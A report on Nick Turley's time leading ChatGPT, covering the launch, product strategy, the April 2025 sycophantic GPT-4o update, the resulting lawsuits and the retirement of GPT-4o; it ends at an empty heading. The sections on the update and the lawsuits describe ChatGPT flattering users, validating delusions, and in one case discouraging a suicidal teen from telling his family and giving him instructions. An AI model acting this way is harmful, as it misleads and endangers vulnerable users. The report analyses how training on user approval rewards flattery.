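# Nick Turley as Head of ChatGPT at OpenAI: his career, decisions and stated views

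## Turley's career, the launch of ChatGPT and the job of leading it

Nick Turley is a technology executive who led ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. He joined the company in the summer of 2022, was on the small team that released ChatGPT that November, and ran the product as it grew from a demo into a service that about a tenth of the world's population used every week. On 15 May 2026, OpenAI reorganized its product teams and moved him from leading ChatGPT to enterprise products, which it sells to companies.

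ChatGPT is a website and app for talking to a language model, which is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict which words come next, then trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. OpenAI runs several models at a time and replaces them often. Most people never pick one, so they get the default, which was GPT-4o from 2024 until August 2025 and then GPT-5. Changing the default changes how ChatGPT talks to hundreds of millions of people, and two of the biggest disputes of Turley's tenure were about such changes.

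### Career and titles

Turley grew up in Itzehoe, in northern Germany, and moved to the US after high school, according to OMR's *Nick Turley*, a speaker biography for a German marketing festival in May 2025. In an August 2025 podcast interview with Lenny Rachitsky (transcript also titled *Nick Turley*), he said he started in philosophy at Brown University, took one programming class because he liked logic, and ended up studying computer science as well. His senior thesis asked whether and why rational people can disagree. He says the thesis is useful when people with very different values have opinions on how a chatbot should behave.

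Turley then held product jobs at Dropbox and Instacart. He says he chose employers for the people, following the head teaching assistant of a course he helped teach to Dropbox and the smartest product people he knew to Instacart. He had been used to taking his time, but he learned to hustle at Instacart during the pandemic, when the whole company was trying to keep the site up.

Turley came to OpenAI through the waitlist for its image generator, DALL·E 2. He asked Joanne Jang, whom he knew from Dropbox, for early access, and she told him he could have it only if he came for an interview. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) write in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that he joined to help develop products that would make money. OpenAI was still mainly a research lab, and nobody seemed sure what he would do. He remembers his first task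 as something like fixing the blinds. Then he sent out non-disclosure agreements, asked what they were for, and learned that they let the company talk to users, which he already knew how to do.

Sources differ on when Turley became head of ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say 2025. Heath, in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, an August 2025 interview for The Verge, says that Turley had led the product's development since the beginning. Turley's LinkedIn profile, which OMR quoted, also had him leading ChatGPT from launch, and OMR called him both "Head of ChatGPT" and "Head of Product for ChatGPT" on the same page. He probably did the work early and got the title later. He was certainly on the launch team, and by July 2025 OpenAI was certainly introducing him as head of ChatGPT on its own podcast. Rachitsky, in *Inside ChatGPT*, the page for his August interview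 with Turley, also calls him a vice president.

The end of his tenure is better documented. The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"*, citing an internal memo obtained by Wired, reported that OpenAI president Greg Brockman had formally taken over product strategy. He had been filling in for Fidji Simo, the executive responsible for it, during her medical leave. Thibault Sottiaux, who ran the coding tool Codex, was put in charge of the central product team and of merging Codex, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Atlas browser into one "super app". Ashley Alexander took over consumer products, and Turley moved to the enterprise division, though it is unknown whether he asked to.

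Turley's move in May need not have been a demotion. Axios reported in *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* that by August 2026 Brockman was building a leadership team that he hoped would carry OpenAI past Anthropic in sales to companies. Its list of senior people who had left that summer includes the chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and Simo, but not Turley. The May move remains the last confirmed news of his position.

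### What the job covered

OMR described the job as leading all "user-facing product teams". Turley at first also oversaw the service for outside developers, but by August 2025 someone else ran that and he kept what he called the various forms of chat, for consumers and for businesses. A product head works on which features to build, how the interface looks, who gets access and at what price, and when products ship. The Information described him as one of the key managers responsible for ChatGPT's look and feel, and said admirers credit him with launching products quickly and helping researchers and engineers agree.

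Researchers train the models. Turley says OpenAI kept the research lab custom of not telling people what to research. A separate Model Behavior team handles tone and personality. Before a new version is released, the team runs what the company calls a "vibe check", in which people talk to the model and judge how it comes across.

These boundaries are not strict, and Turley's remit extended to the model's behavior. He often says that the model is the product, so a product team has to work on it as it would on any other feature. Asked why so many users keep coming back, he gave roughly a third of the credit to improvements in the model, a third to features that research and product built together, such as web search and memory, and a third to ordinary product work like dropping the log-in requirement. Early on he began writing out exactly how the model should respond in various situations,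 and he later learned from a colleague that researchers call this an eval, a set of test cases for scoring a model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that he oversaw the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which turned out to flatter people.

The reporting lines above Turley are less clear. Heath called Sam Altman, the chief executive, "your boss", while Rachitsky, the same month, called Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, "your CPO". Responsibility for product strategy later passed to Simo and then to Brockman. Every decision about ChatGPT should therefore not be assumed to be Turley's own.

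Steering a model relies heavily on feedback from users. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained how this works when he appeared with Turley on the company's podcast, OpenAI (2025). A user who likes a reply can click a thumbs-up. OpenAI uses such signals to build reward models, which score how well a reply would please people, and then trains the chatbot to give replies that score well. Chen conceded that, if badly balanced, this training could teach the model to flatter the user.

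OpenAI also publishes a long document, the Model Spec, that sets out how its models should behave. Chen said, as an example, that when a user arrives with a false belief, the model should work through the question with them and not reject the belief outright. Turley argues that publishing the rules helps outsiders identify the problem when ChatGPT does something objectionable. Either the model has broken the spec, which is a bug, or it has followed the spec, in which case "you know who to criticize", or the spec is too vague and needs more detail. He dislikes secret instructions that push a model to say or not say something.

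ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, meaning people who use it at least once a week, in August 2025. It had 900 million by March 2026, when Turley appeared in BG2Pod's podcast interview *ChatGPT* (2026). This measure counts someone who asked one question that week the same as someone who talked to ChatGPT for six hours a day, so it is a poor guide to how users are faring. Turley cares more about retention, the share of users who are still coming back after, say, three months.

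### The launch in November 2022

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI's main commercial product was its developer service, which let other companies build its models into their own software. Turley saw two problems with it. Every change to a model broke somebody's app, which made it hard to experiment, and OpenAI heard what users thought secondhand, through the developers. Around the time GPT-4 finished training, months before its release, the company decided to make a consumer product.

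ChatGPT began with a hackathon in which volunteers built whatever they thought GPT-4 could do. Nearly everyone's idea was a kind of "super assistant", a general helper for any task, so the code base was named SA Server. ChatGPT still ran on that throwaway code in 2025. The improvised group included someone from the supercomputing team who had once built an iPhone app and a researcher who had written some server code. For a couple of months they tested narrower versions, including a bot that joined meetings and a coding tool, but testers kept wanting to use them for something else. Eventually the group lost patience with specialized tools and decided to release something open-ended and see what people did with it.

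ChatGPT launched ten days later, a deadline Turley says he set. When Rachitsky described this as ten days from hackathon to launch, Turley corrected him, saying that the hackathon came much earlier and the ten days ran from the decision to ship. The research took far longer still, since OpenAI had first trained models to follow instructions and then to do so over several turns of conversation. Developers had already had access to the underlying model, GPT-3.5, for at least six months. The team built the product itself quickly and left a lot out. ChatGPT launched without a record of past conversations, which the team suspected people would want and which was the first thing users asked for.

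Confidence before the launch was not high. Chen recalls that the night before, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. The product was called "Chat with GPT-3.5" until about that night, when the team shortened the name to ChatGPT. Turley defends the clunky original as an accurate description of a research demo. He told BG2Pod that the team planned to wind the demo down after a month.

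The team also argued about whether to use a waitlist. Its engineers knew that the systems could not handle a large number of users, and according to Turley, OpenAI had never before released anything to everyone at once. It released ChatGPT that way, and for free. He now ranks that among the most consequential choices the team made, because people could watch each other discover uses in real time. He read through TikTok comment threads that listed thousands of them. But the site kept going down. OpenAI ran out of the chips that run the model, then out of database connections, and got through the holidays with an error page that showed a short poem, probably written by GPT-3. It first introduced paid subscriptions, at $20 a month, as a way to reduce demand.

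Turley recalls that in the first week he thought on day one that the dashboard was broken, on day two that Japanese Reddit users had found ChatGPT, on day three that it would die off, and on day four that it would change the world. The people involved have told this success story many times, and it has probably become neater over time. But its unflattering parts agree with the account by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who heard from more than 40 current and former employees and call the first ChatGPT a "slapdash demonstration".

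### Learning after release

Turley concluded from the launch that "you won't know what to polish until after you ship". Makers of ordinary software know before release what it does and only wonder whether anyone will like it, he says, but makers of a language model don't fully know what it can do until people try things with it. Polishing it before release therefore tends to improve the wrong things. Use also exposes failures, which researchers need because the standard benchmarks are nearly saturated. He applies the same reasoning to harms, saying that a team that doesn't stop and watch after a launch will miss a great deal "both on the utility and on the risks".

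Chen made a related argument on OpenAI's podcast, saying that the models should have contact with the world and that it's fine if something has to be reverted. Turley compares the move to small, frequent updates to moving from hardware to software. OpenAI used to release a model once, after a long and expensive project, and it had to be right. Each release is less risky now that updates are smaller and the company can reverse them.

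Turley asked "Is it maximally accelerated?" so often that colleagues made the question a Slack emoji, in pink Comic Sans. He describes it as a thought exercise about what the team would do to release something sooner if it were the most important thing in the company. The team doesn't have to act on the answer, but the answer helps it tell which steps must come before a release and which can wait. The question also jolts people from large companies who propose to check back next quarter. He exempts safety. He says a frontier model has to go through a rigorous process before anyone gets it, in which testers try to make it misbehave, outsiders comment, and OpenAI writes up the results.

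The launch is good evidence for Turley's view that a company learns how useful a product is by releasing it. Insiders had trouble being impressed by GPT-3.5, and they were wrong. But this is only one case, and a spectacular one. Turley told BG2Pod that ChatGPT agent, a feature that could carry out tasks on a computer, came slightly too early. The models weren't good enough, and users don't bring their real problems to a tool they don't trust. So a release teaches a company something only if the product already works well enough for people to try it seriously.

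The rule is weaker for risks. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested its technology around 2020 with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, after the companion app Replika had drawn emotionally vulnerable people to OpenAI's technology, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to ChatGPT's users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." A company also learns from use only what it looks for, and in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress in conversations.

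A broader objection came from inside the company in the autumn of 2026. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Webrazzi's *OpenAI'dan ayrılan güvenlik çalışanı, şirketin güvenlik yaklaşımını eleştirdi* (2026) summarizes his main complaint, which is that trial and error is not enough for systems that keep getting more powerful. Robinson was criticizing OpenAI's approach as a whole, and Turley had left ChatGPT months before, but there is still a real disagreement over whether mistakes can be undone.

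Turley partly concedes this by exempting frontier models. But the exemption depends on separating product work, which should be fast, from models, which need process, and he also says that the model is the product. A routine update to the default model's personality is both product work and a model change.

### The searchable chats

ChatGPT lets people share a conversation by link. For a time, the sharing screen also had a checkbox that made the conversation discoverable through Google, and some users ticked it without understanding what it did. In the summer of 2025, after fairly intimate conversations appeared in search results, OpenAI called the feature an experiment and withdrew it.

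Heath asked Turley about it that August. He called the underlying idea "perfectly good". People learn what ChatGPT is for by seeing what others do with it, and he wanted to make that easier, which was more or less an attempt to build the lucky conditions of the 2022 launch into the product. He said one could argue either that everybody who opted in knew what they were doing or that many ticked the box by accident. OpenAI eventually decided that this was probably not the way to do it. He added that a product with 700 million users has to allow for people who read the interface less closely than the early enthusiasts did.

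That reasonably explains why the feature had to go, but it is a weaker example of something OpenAI could learn only by releasing a product. The problem didn't involve an unforeseen ability of a language model. People often misread checkboxes, and a test with a few dozen ordinary users might well have shown that they misread this one. Withdrawing a feature also doesn't fully undo its release, since anyone who had already read a stranger's conversation would still know what it said.

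### What he wanted ChatGPT to become

The idea of a super assistant continued after the hackathon. Turley described it to Rachitsky as something that can help with any task, knows your goals well enough that you don't have to explain each problem from scratch, and can do whatever "a smart, empathetic human with a computer could do for you". He has doubts about the word "assistant", since few people outside Silicon Valley have ever had one. He also finds it almost dystopian to imagine using all software through a chat window. Chat was the quickest thing to ship in 2022, and he is baffled by how many companies copied it.

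A strategy document that became public through the US antitrust case against Google described the aim of making ChatGPT people's interface to the internet. When Heath brought it up, Turley said, "I did write that document," and stood by the thesis that ChatGPT would have to do more and more of what a browser does.

He had also testified in that case in 2025, when Google faced a possible forced sale of its Chrome browser. The press took his testimony to mean that OpenAI wanted to buy it. Turley told Heath that this was "taken horribly out of context", and that he had said many parties would consider buying Chrome if it came on the market, including OpenAI. That is milder than announcing a wish to buy, so the correction is fair, but it still leaves OpenAI as a possible bidder for the world's most used browser, as one would expect from the document. In August 2025 he said only that the company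 was exploring various things. By the following May it had its own browser, Atlas.

The other way to reach the same goal was to bring the rest of the internet into ChatGPT. OpenAI had already let people build customized versions of the chatbot, called GPTs, but Turley thought they had come too early for consumers because they could do little that the plain model couldn't. He wanted people to be able to start businesses on ChatGPT and reach customers through its huge audience. In October 2025 this became a plan to make ChatGPT a kind of operating system that would run other companies' apps. Five months later, with the work unfinished, he told BG2Pod that ChatGPT still felt too much like a computer terminal and needed to feel more like an operating system. He had made much the same point to Rachitsky the previous summer, comparing ChatGPT to MS-DOS before Windows. In September 2026, after Turley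 had left the product, OpenAI announced that developers could launch "native experiences" directly inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week.

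## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a routine update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Turley oversaw the update. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' own interests. Its mildest form is praise, but according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

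The ordinary training on users' feedback that Chen described can produce sycophancy even when nobody asks for flattery. Users' approval is one part of a reply's rating, which also reflects whether the answer is correct, safe and consistent with the Model Spec. The rating depends heavily on how much weight each part gets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest reply to a bad business plan scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, while a gushing reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If quality makes up 80% of the rating, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.58. If the two count equally, the gushing reply scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60.

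Sycophancy was a known risk before the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a researcher had warned of "sycophant models" in 2021, that Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, and that OpenAI had recently listed it as something ChatGPT should avoid.

### Counting who comes back

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. "This was controversial at the time," Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His colleagues were used to judging a demo like DALL·E by whether it impressed people, and he remembers them asking why it would matter if anyone used the thing.

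Turley had practical reasons to want quantitative data. After the launch he filled whole weeks with 15-minute user interviews. He normally stops interviewing when he can predict what the next person will say, but with ChatGPT he never reached that point, so he built a data science team before he built a product team. He also told Rachitsky, in *Nick Turley*, that the "elephant in the room" early on was whether people would keep coming back to ChatGPT once the novelty wore off.

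Rachitsky asked Turley about reported retention figures of roughly 90% after one month and 80% after six. Turley wouldn't confirm them, but he said retention had improved even as the typical new user became less of an early adopter. He prefers retention to time spent because a better assistant should finish the job in fewer turns. That is a good argument against measuring time spent, but retention counts people who return because the assistant flatters them along with those who return because it is useful. By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team.

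### From HH back to GG

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, hoping to improve its science, coding and intuition. OpenAI picked a handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety tests, then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different users. A version that staff came to call HH did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

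The Model Behavior team then did its vibe check and thought HH felt off, according to one member. HH pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI's account is milder: it says that testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some worried more about tone and style while others felt that the behavior was slightly off. Both accounts might be true, since OpenAI also says it had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and people can complain on Slack without recording a formal test result. Still, it matters whether the company overrode a vague unease or a warning about the exact fault that users then found.

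OpenAI released HH, which had scored well and pleased test users, despite its own experts' doubts. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, to limit the flattery. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. The ChatGPT teams also met that Monday in an improvised war room in San Francisco. Turley recalls thinking, "We need to solve it frickin' quickly."

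The rollback restored GG, the version from late March. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, and it probably was more balanced than HH. But Altman posted on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", which implies that GG was also too flattering. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding.

Signs of trouble had appeared before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. The rollback therefore removed only the worst version of the problem, which remained in the default model for months.

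It is unclear who made the final decision to release HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say Turley was overseeing the update, but they don't name the person who overruled Model Behavior, and OpenAI's account uses only "we". Much of what outsiders know about the internal argument comes from unnamed employees. Turley's responsibility for the update doesn't establish that he personally dismissed the warning.

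### OpenAI's post-mortems

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days. It said the update had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. On his technology blog, Willison (2025) recalled that he had called this post "relatively thin". He was much happier with the longer one of 2 May, which he compared to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

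In the May post, OpenAI attributed the problem to a combination of changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and updates involving memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

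OpenAI missed the problem partly because its launch process had no test for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, including emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of that process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. The A/B test measured ratings, preferences and usage, which made it a poor substitute for a sycophancy test. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then checked the result against more measures of approval, so a bias toward flattery could get through both stages.

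OpenAI's April promises included changes to training and system prompts, more testing by users before release, and a choice of default personalities. The May post went further:

- OpenAI would formally treat personality, deception, hallucination and similar problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing.
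- Some updates would get an optional "alpha" phase, so that volunteers could give feedback first.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It hadn't done this properly in April because it expected the change to be minor.

The commitment to block launches matters most, because under such a rule the testers' doubts could have stopped HH in April. Someone must still decide how much doubt is enough to block a launch, probably under pressure to ship. A sycophancy test can also catch only the forms of flattery that its designers thought to include.

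### How Turley explained it

When Turley and Chen discussed the incident on OpenAI's podcast that July, Chen said that only a small fraction of power users had flagged the problem and that many ordinary users hadn't noticed it. He thought the company had caught it fairly early and responded with appropriate seriousness. Turley said he was proud of how it had acted. But Chen's observation is also worrying, because people who believe the flattery have little reason to complain about it, which makes complaints from enthusiasts an unreliable way to detect harm to everyone else.

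Turley gave a fuller account in August, in an interview that Rachitsky recorded the day before GPT-5's launch. He said the update had made ChatGPT more likely to say things that sound good in the moment, such as telling someone they were right to break up with their boyfriend, and he called this "really dangerous". He said OpenAI now measured sycophancy with every release and that GPT-5 was an improvement, but he gave no figures. He also cited the episode as an example of what OpenAI learns by releasing a model.

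His main defense, given in *Nick Turley*, is that OpenAI has no reason to maximize the time people spend in ChatGPT, because people subscribe if the product solves their problems. He therefore considers sycophancy a bug rather than part of the design. The rollback is some evidence for this, since a company that cared only about engagement would have had little reason to withdraw the version that did best in its own A/B test.

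But HH did better on how often users came back, not on time spent, and return visits are what Turley's team wanted. He could reply that he means retention after about three months, which a short trial can't capture. That would be a better measure, but someone who has come to depend on constant validation may well still be using ChatGPT after three months. In its own research with MIT, OpenAI had found that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average, and in October 2025 Turley was still circulating a target for daily users. So the subscription model weakens one bad incentive, but OpenAI still has an incentive to make ChatGPT hard to give up.

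### Reported crises and lawsuits

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of the people were hospitalized and three died. In other conversations from that period, ChatGPT told a mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits in another dimension, and told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation.

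These cases are serious, but they don't show how common such harm is or whether a particular person would have fallen ill anyway. OpenAI later analyzed a sample of conversations from after GPT-5's release and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure doesn't isolate ChatGPT's effect either, since some people with these illnesses will use any product this popular. Altman described the risk as one of serious problems for a very small percentage of users in fragile states. Mental health professionals told the reporters that he might be understating it, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

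The best-known case is Adam Raine's. He was a California teenager who first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, began talking to it about suicide in March 2025, and died in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and finally gave him practical instructions. His parents filed a wrongful-death suit in August. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, but this was not an admission about the cause of his death. The March conversations came before the HH update, so it can't explain how they began.

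More families sued that autumn. In a memorandum filed with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), plaintiffs' lawyers argued that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to foster dependency through "heightened sycophancy", memory of intimate details and human-like displays of empathy. The Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups bringing the suits, says in its *Case Update* that they arise from GPT-4o. The suits therefore cover much more than HH, which was in use for only a few days.

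On 3 February 2026 the court brought twelve cases together so that one judge could manage them. OpenAI supported the move, and the Raine family and First County Bank opposed it. The bank represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that OpenAI had failed to halt a separate suit over those deaths. That suit alleges that ChatGPT validated the son's belief that his mother was spying on him.

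By December 2026 there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If ChatGPT is legally a product, the families can use strict liability, under which a company may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, notes that courts have usually treated software as a service and that it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models. The families also allege negligence, which doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT is a product.

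Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states sued on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims and cite sycophancy as evidence that it tried to manipulate users and build dependency. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect but that its age-specific protections go beyond those of many competitors. It pointed to parental controls and break reminders.

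The families' cases were still before the San Francisco court when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December 2026. A court can coordinate the suits or let one proceed without finding that the claims are true. The plaintiffs have unusual evidence, because chat logs preserve what ChatGPT wrote and when. Causation is harder to prove, since the logs don't show what a person would have done without those replies or with a less flattering model.

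### Tests of later models

Outside tests in October 2025 support Turley's statement that GPT-5 was an improvement, at least for conversations about mental health. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting problems and giving advice suited to a particular condition. It couldn't detect harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges, which is a large gap because the worst reported cases unfolded that way. OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable. A lab at MIT also found GPT-5 significantly better in simulated crises, though the model still responded poorly to people who said they felt addicted to chatbots.

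These tests covered how a model handles distress, which only partly overlaps with sycophancy, since a model can respond well to someone in crisis and still praise a bad business plan. They are also a year old and can't establish how flattering OpenAI's 2026 models are. The newer lawsuits contain allegations about 2026, not measurements. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 became the default. His family alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and romanticized death.

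## The removal of GPT-4o and users' attachment to it

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model on Thursday, 7 August 2025, and removed GPT-4o for most users the same day without warning. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of the protest that followed. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (2025) thought the ethics were complicated, because ChatGPT ought to be more careful with personal advice, but people who already relied on it for that would suddenly lose something.

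Users filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum with complaints, some about broken work routines and others much more personal. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life".

Altman relented within days and called the sudden removal a mistake. Thurrott's *ChatGPT's Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls* reports that over the weekend, subscribers to the $20 Plus plan could get GPT-4o back by switching on "show legacy models" in their settings, and that OpenAI returned it to the main menu for all paying users on Tuesday, 12 August. Free users, who were the vast majority, stayed with GPT-5.

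On 4 August 2025, eight days before it restored GPT-4o, OpenAI admitted in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that the model had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 gave replies the company considered "non-ideal" over 25% less often in mental health emergencies. The people who most wanted GPT-4o back may therefore have included some of the users it had served especially poorly.

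### Turley's explanation

Heath interviewed Turley the week after the launch and asked whether OpenAI had removed the old model to save money. Turley said it "definitely wasn't a cost thing". He said he wanted simplicity, because ordinary users found it overwhelming to choose a model for each question and had consistently asked OpenAI to choose for them. OpenAI had deliberately kept the old models on its $200 Pro plan, but Turley said its mistake was not realizing how many heavy users were on the cheaper plans.

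Turley modeled the fix on macOS, which is simple for most people but lets enthusiasts open the terminal and change anything. ChatGPT would get a setting that revealed the full list of models. He normally hates adding a setting just because people disagree, but he thought opinion was polarized enough here to justify one. Usage was growing despite the protest, so the usage data gave him no reason to reverse course. He said that hosting old models costs money, but that chasing near-term metrics is usually how a product gets ruined.

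Simplicity is a good reason to hide a list of models from people who don't want it, but a weaker reason to remove the models, since OpenAI could have put them behind a setting from the start. The term "power users" also describes only some of the people who objected. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, while 13% described relying on it for work and other practical purposes. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so the percentages describe a small and vocal group, but many in that group missed the model's personality more than the ability to choose between models.

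Lai also argues that losing the choice of model turned private grievances into a protest about rights. That's plausible, especially for people who had paid for the choice. The statistical support is weaker. The study looked for an association between language about lost choice and language about rights and consent, but people who use one are likely to use the other anyway.

Turley told Heath he was surprised by how strongly users felt about one model, as opposed to ChatGPT overall. He had some reason to expect it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2024 survey for OpenAI that found users sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, with heavy users reporting slightly more distress. Platformer also reports that five days before GPT-5 came out, about 200 people in San Francisco held a funeral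 for Claude 3, which Anthropic had withdrawn.

### Fifteen days' notice

Turley said he would love to keep GPT-4o if there was no major reason to retire it. If OpenAI did retire it, he wanted to tell people when and how, as the company already did for developers and enterprise customers. VentureBeat reported that Altman promised "plenty of notice". Neither man said how much notice that would be. Platformer argued that people deserved at least several months.

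On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. The company said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The announcement is signed "OpenAI", so it doesn't show what part Turley played in the decision.

OpenAI gave users the advance notice Turley had promised, but 15 days was hardly the "plenty" of notice Altman had spoken of. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom GPTs until 3 April, about nine weeks after the announcement, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

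The 0.1% figure also understates demand, because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o. In August 2025 Turley had put subscribers at about 20 million, or roughly 3% of weekly users. If that share still held, 0.1% of all users would be, by a rough calculation, 3% to 4% of the people who could choose GPT-4o, which is still a small minority.

Moving elsewhere was also difficult. Wu notes that developers could still use a fixed version of GPT-4o from November 2024, but that on 17 February OpenAI removed the later version that had matched the one in ChatGPT.

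Users protested more in February than they had in August. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and posting peaked around the final retirement. A language model sorted the posts by theme and by the reasons they gave. Among the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o:

- 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship
- 31% cited its conversational style or the quality of its replies
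- 29% cited users' rights
- 28% said that nothing equivalent had replaced it

A post could be counted under two reasons. Only about 2% of the posts that could be interpreted were mainly about finding an alternative. The hashtag attracted people who wanted the model back, so the posts don't show how other users felt.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT generations, instead favors reading the protest as a grief reaction by attached users, not a rational assessment of lost capability. That reading looks too simple given Wu's figures, since someone can grieve for a chatbot and also be right that its successor is a worse writing partner.

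### Choosing a friend

Heath read Turley some of the Reddit comments, including one from a user who said they had lost their only friend overnight. Turley answered that when he sees people call ChatGPT their "only and best friend", it "doesn't feel like the type of thing that I wanted to build". He called it a side effect that OpenAI should take seriously and study closely.

Asked later in the same interview about ChatGPT's new selectable personalities, he said that picking one was "like choosing a friend". People choose friends whose personality they like, he said, and then the friends change together over time. He expected ChatGPT to work similarly, with a personality as the starting point and a good deal of customization afterward.

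The two statements are compatible if he is objecting to the word "only". OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes a similar distinction, treating attachment as concerning when it is exclusive and comes at the expense of a person's real relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

Building a product that respects this line is harder. A personality that a user picked, and that has adapted to them for a year, is difficult to replace. In Wu's sample, 63% of the posts that valued GPT-4o for personalized help or shared history also mentioned trust or a continuing relationship. These are protesters' posts and can't show that personalization causes attachment, but they are what one would expect to see if it did. When OpenAI offers everyone a friend, it can't control which users will make it their only one. Turley may well be right that he never intended this,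 but it was a predictable side effect of the product he was describing.

He also promised to bring GPT-4o's warmth to GPT-5, which might cause a separate problem. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* (2025) cites an Oxford Internet Institute paper that found that training language models to be warmer made them less reliable.

### The struggling family member

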